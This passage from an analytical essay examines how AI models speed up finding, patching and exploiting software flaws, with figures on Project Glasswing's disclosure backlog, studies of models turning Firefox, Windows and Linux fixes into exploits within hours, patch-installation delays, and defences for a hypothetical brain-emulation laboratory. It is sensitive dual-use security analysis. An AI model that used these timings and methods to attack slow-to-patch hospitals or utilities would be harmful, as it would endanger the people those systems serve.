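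Some defenders might not get access to that AI. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company decides which security professionals may use its models with fewer restrictions. If the best models belonged to companies in the leading state, its government might keep them from the rival. The rival would then have to build its own or use models that anyone can download, and it would probably miss more flaws.

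The rival would, however, have help defending widely used software. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone who wants to repair a system's flaws as one defender. If the rival's laboratory uses Firefox, it benefits from Mozilla's repairs. A leading state that wanted to keep a Firefox flaw for its own use would have to leave its citizens exposed, or protect them and hope that nobody noticed. But the laboratory would have to search its custom software itself, including the program that controls its microscopes, which perhaps ten people in the world have read.

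### A few years of attack

Hanson expects attackers to win for a while. In his 2026 Overcoming Bias post *The Coming Hackastrophe*, he argues that developers have known for decades how to write fairly secure software but have usually been in too much of a hurry to do it. The work humans had to do to find and use holes protected the resulting software, he says, and AI is removing that protection. Security experts told him that finding and using holes in insecure systems is much easier than patching them.

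Hanson therefore expects a period, starting within a few years and perhaps lasting a few years, when most software is easy to hack. Companies would respond by dropping features and offering fewer products while they rewrote their code with secure designs. AI could help with the rewriting, but he thinks progress will be slow at first because AI has little secure software to learn from.

Early figures show no such wave yet. The security firm VulnCheck counted 1,061 AI-found vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026, and attackers had used 14 of them, according to CyberScoop. That is 1.3 percent, the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. But the count covers only public flaws, so it would miss any that a state keeps secret.

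Heldt and colleagues' results give Hanson some support, since repair did worse than attack in three of five environments. The Firefox case is evidence against his view, though Mozilla is an unusually capable defender with early access to a leading model. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

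Anthropic also sees "reason for optimism" in the long run, because the same models can repair existing software and write new software with far fewer bugs. It wants Project Glasswing to help give defenders a "durable advantage". This is a goal more than a forecast, and it comes from a company that sells the models. Anthropic also warns that the defensive work might take years while AI's abilities advance within months.

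Hanson and Anthropic disagree less than they seem to, since both think that better software can eventually favour defence. The hacking argument depends largely on whether emulated hackers would arrive before or after that happens. If the period that favours attackers starts within a few years and lasts a few more, it will end well before the late 2040s, Schons's optimistic guess for the first human emulation. The leading state's emulated hackers would then face software that AI had searched and partly rewritten for more than a decade. They would do much better if companies kept adding carelessly written code as fast as AI could fix it, because there would always be new flaws to exploit.

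## From a known flaw to a protected machine

A defender who finds a flaw is no safer until somebody changes the machines that contain it. That takes six steps, and automation speeds up some parts of the process much more than others.

| Step | What automation speeds up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Reproducing the flaw, discarding obvious false alarms | An expert's judgement of whether attackers could really use it |
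| Report | Writing it | Getting the maintainers' attention |
| Repair | Drafting a fix | Agreement among the people responsible for the code |
| Testing | Running the program's own tests | Trying the fix on customers' equipment |
| Release | Building the new version | The release calendar, and other companies that reuse the code |
| Installation | Downloading the fix | Approvals, service contracts, restarts and downtime |

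Verification takes more work than it seems to. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, engineers used AI models to look for weaknesses in the institute's own research platform. Having a model read the source code took the least effort to set up but the most human time overall. Many of the problems were less serious than reported, and only the most experienced engineers could tell which. A leading state could copy such engineers, so emulation would help more here than at any later step.

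### Project Glasswing's backlog

The fullest public record of these steps comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic also searches open-source software itself. By May 22, 2026, its models had found 23,019 possible flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by the same day Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 97. According to Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Anthropic had validated only 467 of the 1,596. It sent the other 1,129 unchecked because maintainers had asked for them.

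Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing the fixes, and many had too much to do. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* points out that most people who do this work for open-source projects are unpaid volunteers.

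The latest figures from Anthropic (2026) show more patches but also a longer queue.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, the number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing queue. Some of the queued reports won't need a fix, though, since 3,225 of the reports were sent without an outside check.

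Repairs of the flaws reported through Glasswing have been slow, but they have not stalled. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which calls the results a "staggering failure", counts only 217 fixed flaws, 15 more than in September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, explains that the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. The larger count was 421 in September, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), so it has grown by 208 since then.

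VulnCheck's criticism of the findings' quality is better supported. Anthropic reports that 94.2 percent of its findings are real, but outside firms have checked only 6,376 of them, and the rate counts duplicates as real. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Curl's lead maintainer assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an interest in the dispute, but the lower assessments came from the maintainers.

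Anthropic has a queue of almost 33,000 possible flaws that it has not reported to anyone. Many are surely false alarms or duplicates, but a state that stole the list would get a large head start on its own search.

Organisations that repair their own code move much faster. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies not having to go through volunteers. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its October 2026 release and 1,093 in November's, up from around 100 a month a year earlier, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). For companies like these, the slowest step is now getting customers to install the fixes.

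### How a fix gives away the flaw

Suppose FFmpeg's maintainers repair its slice-counting flaw by adding a line that rejects any frame with more than 65,534 slices. Anyone who compares the old and new versions will see that line and learn from it where the flaw is and what kind of video triggers it on machines still running the old version.

For open-source software, the comparison is easy because the changed lines are public, often before the new version is ready to install. For software like Windows, an attacker has to compare the compiled files, which used to take scarce specialists a long time. *CyberBinGym* (2026), a test of how well AI agents do this, traces the idea back to research from 2008.

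The software industry usually waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details of a flaw. The delay gives users time to update, but protects them only from attackers who can't work out the details from the patch.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's models can turn a security fix into a working attack. The team took 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. For each one, the model got the lines Mozilla had changed, the component's name, the severity rating, and two builds of the component, from before and after the fix. It had no internet access, and the team had removed the test that Mozilla's developers wrote for the flaw. The model first had to crash the old build but not the new one, to prove that it had found the right flaw. Then it had to read a random secret from a file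 that web code should never be able to reach.

Claude Mythos Preview caused the right crash for 14 of the 18 fixes and built working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. Firefox users could not have installed the fix behind that first exploit for another 18 days, because Mozilla had published the changed code but had not yet released the new version. The component ran on its own in these tests, though, so an attacker would also have to get past the browser's other defences.

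The Windows test used 21 flaws in the kernel, all from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models had only compiled files, Microsoft's short public notice about each flaw, and standard analysis tools. They had to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. Mythos Preview did this with eight of the flaws for $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit. The slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*. These exploits help only someone who can already run programs on the machine, so an intruder would first need another flaw or a stolen password.

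More than half of the fixes in each test did not lead to an exploit, and none of the other models completed one for Windows. But each model had only three tries per flaw, and there are stronger models now. Models that anyone can use also do well on some targets. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) used such models to turn public fixes for Linux into attacks on Android phones, whose kernel is based on Linux. From 152 candidate flaws reported over 33 months, the researchers reproduced 38 and built 17 working exploits.

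### The attacker's window

Both the attacker and the defender can start work when a fix becomes visible. If installing the fix takes *I* hours and building an exploit takes *E* hours, the attacker's window is

*I* − *E* hours.

A machine is safe if the fix is installed before the exploit exists. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating company computers, forces a restart on day 11, 264 hours after the fix comes out. An attacker who needs 5.7 hours to build the exploit has about 258 hours to attack a machine that waits for the forced restart.

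The table shows the window in days for several exploit times and four kinds of target. The 87-day figure is the median time to patch flaws that attackers are known to use. The 181-day figure is the median time for the Linux fixes in Shehada and Qian's study to reach Google's Pixel phones.

| Time to build the exploit | Windows with Autopatch (11 days) | Firefox (19 days) | Flaws known to be in use (87 days) | Pixel phones (181 days) |
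|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | None | None | 57 | 151 |
| 14 days | None | 5 | 73 | 167 |
| 5.7 hours | 10.8 | 18.8 | 86.8 | 180.8 |
| 3.4 minutes | 11.0 | 19.0 | 87.0 | 181.0 |

The first row used to be realistic. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 exploits took a month or more to appear. An attacker who needed a month was too late to use the exploit on a Windows machine that updated in 11 days. An attacker who needs 5.7 hours has nearly the whole 11 days. Working 100 times faster again, as in the last row, adds only about 5.6 hours, or 2 percent. The Firefox column slightly understates the window because the 19 days run only until Mozilla releases the new version, and users still have to restart their browsers.

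Cheap AI has therefore already given attackers most of the advantage they can get from speed, and the leading state's rivals can use that AI too. Emulated hackers would gain much more from their speed if defenders installed fixes within hours. If a laboratory takes six hours to install a fix, an attacker who needs 5.7 hours to prepare an attack has 18 minutes left to carry it out, while one who needs 3.4 minutes has almost the full six hours.

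A larger workforce could also build exploits for more of the fixes. Of the flaws Microsoft fixed in November, 535 let an attacker gain higher privileges. If eight in every 21 of those yielded an exploit, at $2,000 per exploit, an attacker would get about 200 for $400,000. But most would be redundant, because the November update fixes all of these flaws at once, so a machine open to one of the exploits is open to the rest.

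### How long installation takes

Three large sets of records measure installation differently.

- Verizon's study of more than 13,000 organisations put the median time to patch a flaw fully at 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to CyberScoop. The organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be in use.
- The credit rating firm Moody's, using data from February 2026, found a median of 87 days for flaws known to be in use and 107 for others, as Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports. AI may have changed these times since.
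- Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, looks at individual machines and programs. Of the cases where something still had a flaw on the government's list, 35 percent remained open 28 days after the flaw joined the list, and 9 percent had no prospect of a fix soon.

Organisations take a median of 43 days to finish installing fixes, and a new batch comes out every month, so a typical organisation is always exposed to some known flaw. Of the 332 exploited flaws that CrowdSec tracked for *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026), 36 percent came under attack within a day of publication.

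Abbasi reports that organisations closed more cases in 2025 than in any earlier year, but that the number of cases had grown from 69 million to 527 million in four years. Verizon suggests that the data may show a "speed of light", a limit on how fast any process can go if it depends on human sorting, scheduled maintenance and approvals. Abbasi's company, Qualys, sells automated patching, so it has a reason to agree. Organisations also have good reasons for some of these delays, since a faulty update can stop a hospital's computers just as an attacker can.

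Defenders can save time by rushing only the urgent fixes. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. At one large agency, only 1 percent of flaws fell into that group and 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop.

This works only if the agency can tell which flaws attackers will be able to use, and AI makes that harder. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's experiment as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14 and built a full exploit for at least one.

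### Machines that rarely get updates

Fixes take even longer to install on much of the equipment that runs factories, hospitals and laboratories. Xiao and colleagues mention fixed maintenance schedules, firmware (the software built into a device) that only the manufacturer can change, and contracts that guarantee a machine will keep running. If a plant updates its controllers once a year and fixes appear at random times, the average delay before a fix is installed is six months. Building the exploit in minutes instead of hours gives an attacker about a tenth of one percent more time to use it before then.

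A fix may also have to pass through several companies before it reaches the device. Billions of devices use an encryption library called wolfSSL. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website or server is genuine. The library's maintainers have fixed the flaw, so it counts as patched. But a company that built wolfSSL into a door controller still has to add the fix to its firmware, and the building's owner then has to install the update. Companies can also miss fixes. Only three of the 17 Linux flaws that Shehada and Qian exploited appeared in Android's security bulletins, which suggests that phone makers often don't know which fixes they need. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) describes a similar problem within single projects, where developers fix the current code but leave the flaw in versions that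 people still use.

An emulation laboratory would have equipment like this. Suppose a microscope takes eight months to image one brain and installing an update would interrupt the scan. The laboratory would probably postpone the update, and attackers would have until the end of the scan to exploit the flaw. If the manufacturer had gone out of business, there would be no update to install.

### Defences that need no patch

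A laboratory in that position can still try to notice intruders, limit where they can go, recover from what they do, or keep them from connecting at all. These measures also work against zero-days, but each has drawbacks.

**Detection.** In AISI's exercise on its own platform, an AI agent started with a researcher's ordinary access and chained five steps to reach other people's data. Finding that route cost less than £150. A basic commercial alarm system detected nothing, but a more advanced one flagged some of the agent's behaviour, including repeated attempts to use other credentials.

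The better system also needs somebody to check its alarms. If a laboratory's computers log 20 million events a day and the system wrongly flags one in 200,000, it will raise 100 false alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, checking them takes 25 hours, a day's work for about three people. AI could do most of this checking and cut off suspicious accounts immediately, which matters against intruders who finish in minutes. But if the alarm is false, a researcher loses access in the middle of an experiment.

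**Separation.** Dividing a network into parts prevents one stolen password from giving access to all of it. If the extra logins and file transfers take each of 400 employees ten minutes a day, the laboratory loses 67 hours of work a day, or about eight employees' work. The benefit is uncertain against the best attackers, since the separate domains in AISI's range Zero Energy did not stop AI models. But each extra step an intruder must take gives the alarms another chance to detect the intrusion.

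**Backups** protect against deletion and sabotage but not against theft. At $20 per terabyte, a copy of one emulated person would cost about $34,000 to store, while a second copy of the raw scans of one brain, at over a billion terabytes, would cost more than $20 billion. A laboratory would therefore keep many copies of its models and software, but might have only one copy of the scans it would need to check the models against. It would also have to keep old backups, because if saboteurs had been altering a model for eight months, every backup from those months would be suspect.

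Disconnecting a machine from outside networks is the most reliable way to stop remote attackers, but it slows research and stops automatic updates. A compromise is to disconnect only while a fix is waiting to be installed. If fixes come out once a month and take 11 days to install, the laboratory would be offline for more than a third of the time, compared with about 3 percent if it can install them in a day. An electricity company or a hospital could seldom disconnect even for that long, because so many other organisations depend on its connections.

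Defenders can also filter incoming traffic for known attacks, which CrowdSec calls a virtual patch. A filter takes effect quickly and needs no restart, but an attacker may be able to disguise the attack. As with an ordinary fix, anyone who obtains the filter can also learn from it what to try on unprotected machines.

### Protecting the leading state first

Emulated engineers could verify, repair and test at their own speed, but this would help the leading state as a whole only modestly. Repairing a serious flaw now takes about two weeks, and installing the repair takes a median of 43 more days by Verizon's measure, for a total of about 57 days. If emulations cut the two weeks to almost nothing, the total would fall by about a quarter.

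The state's own emulation program could do much better, because it owns much of its software, can approve its own downtime, and doesn't have to show its fixes to anyone. It could plausibly repair most of the flaws it knows about within days, except those in equipment it can't stop or change.

Software that both sides use is harder to protect. If the leading state reports a flaw in Windows to Microsoft, the fix protects its rivals too, and a rival can study it to find the flaw and attack organisations in the leading state that are slow to install the fix. If the state gives a secret fix only to its own agencies, every patched machine holds a copy that a rival might obtain. Suppose each copy has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a rival. The risk that the fix gets out is then 1 percent with 100 patched machines and 63 percent with 10,000. A rival that obtained the fix could have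 an exploit within hours, while nearly everyone else in the leading state still lacked the fix.

A secret fix is therefore practical for a laboratory and perhaps a few command centres, but not for a country. Emulated programmers could try to hide the fix by rewriting the whole component, so a rival would have to search thousands of changes for the one that mattered. This might delay a rival with good AI by days, and a rewrite in a memory-safe language would also remove other flaws. But the state would still have to get the new version onto everyone's machines.

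The leading state could thus protect its laboratory well before it protected its power companies and hospitals, which would stay open to attack for months after each fix came out. If a rival without emulations failed to break into the laboratory, it could threaten the power companies and hospitals instead, using published fixes and a few thousand dollars' worth of AI.
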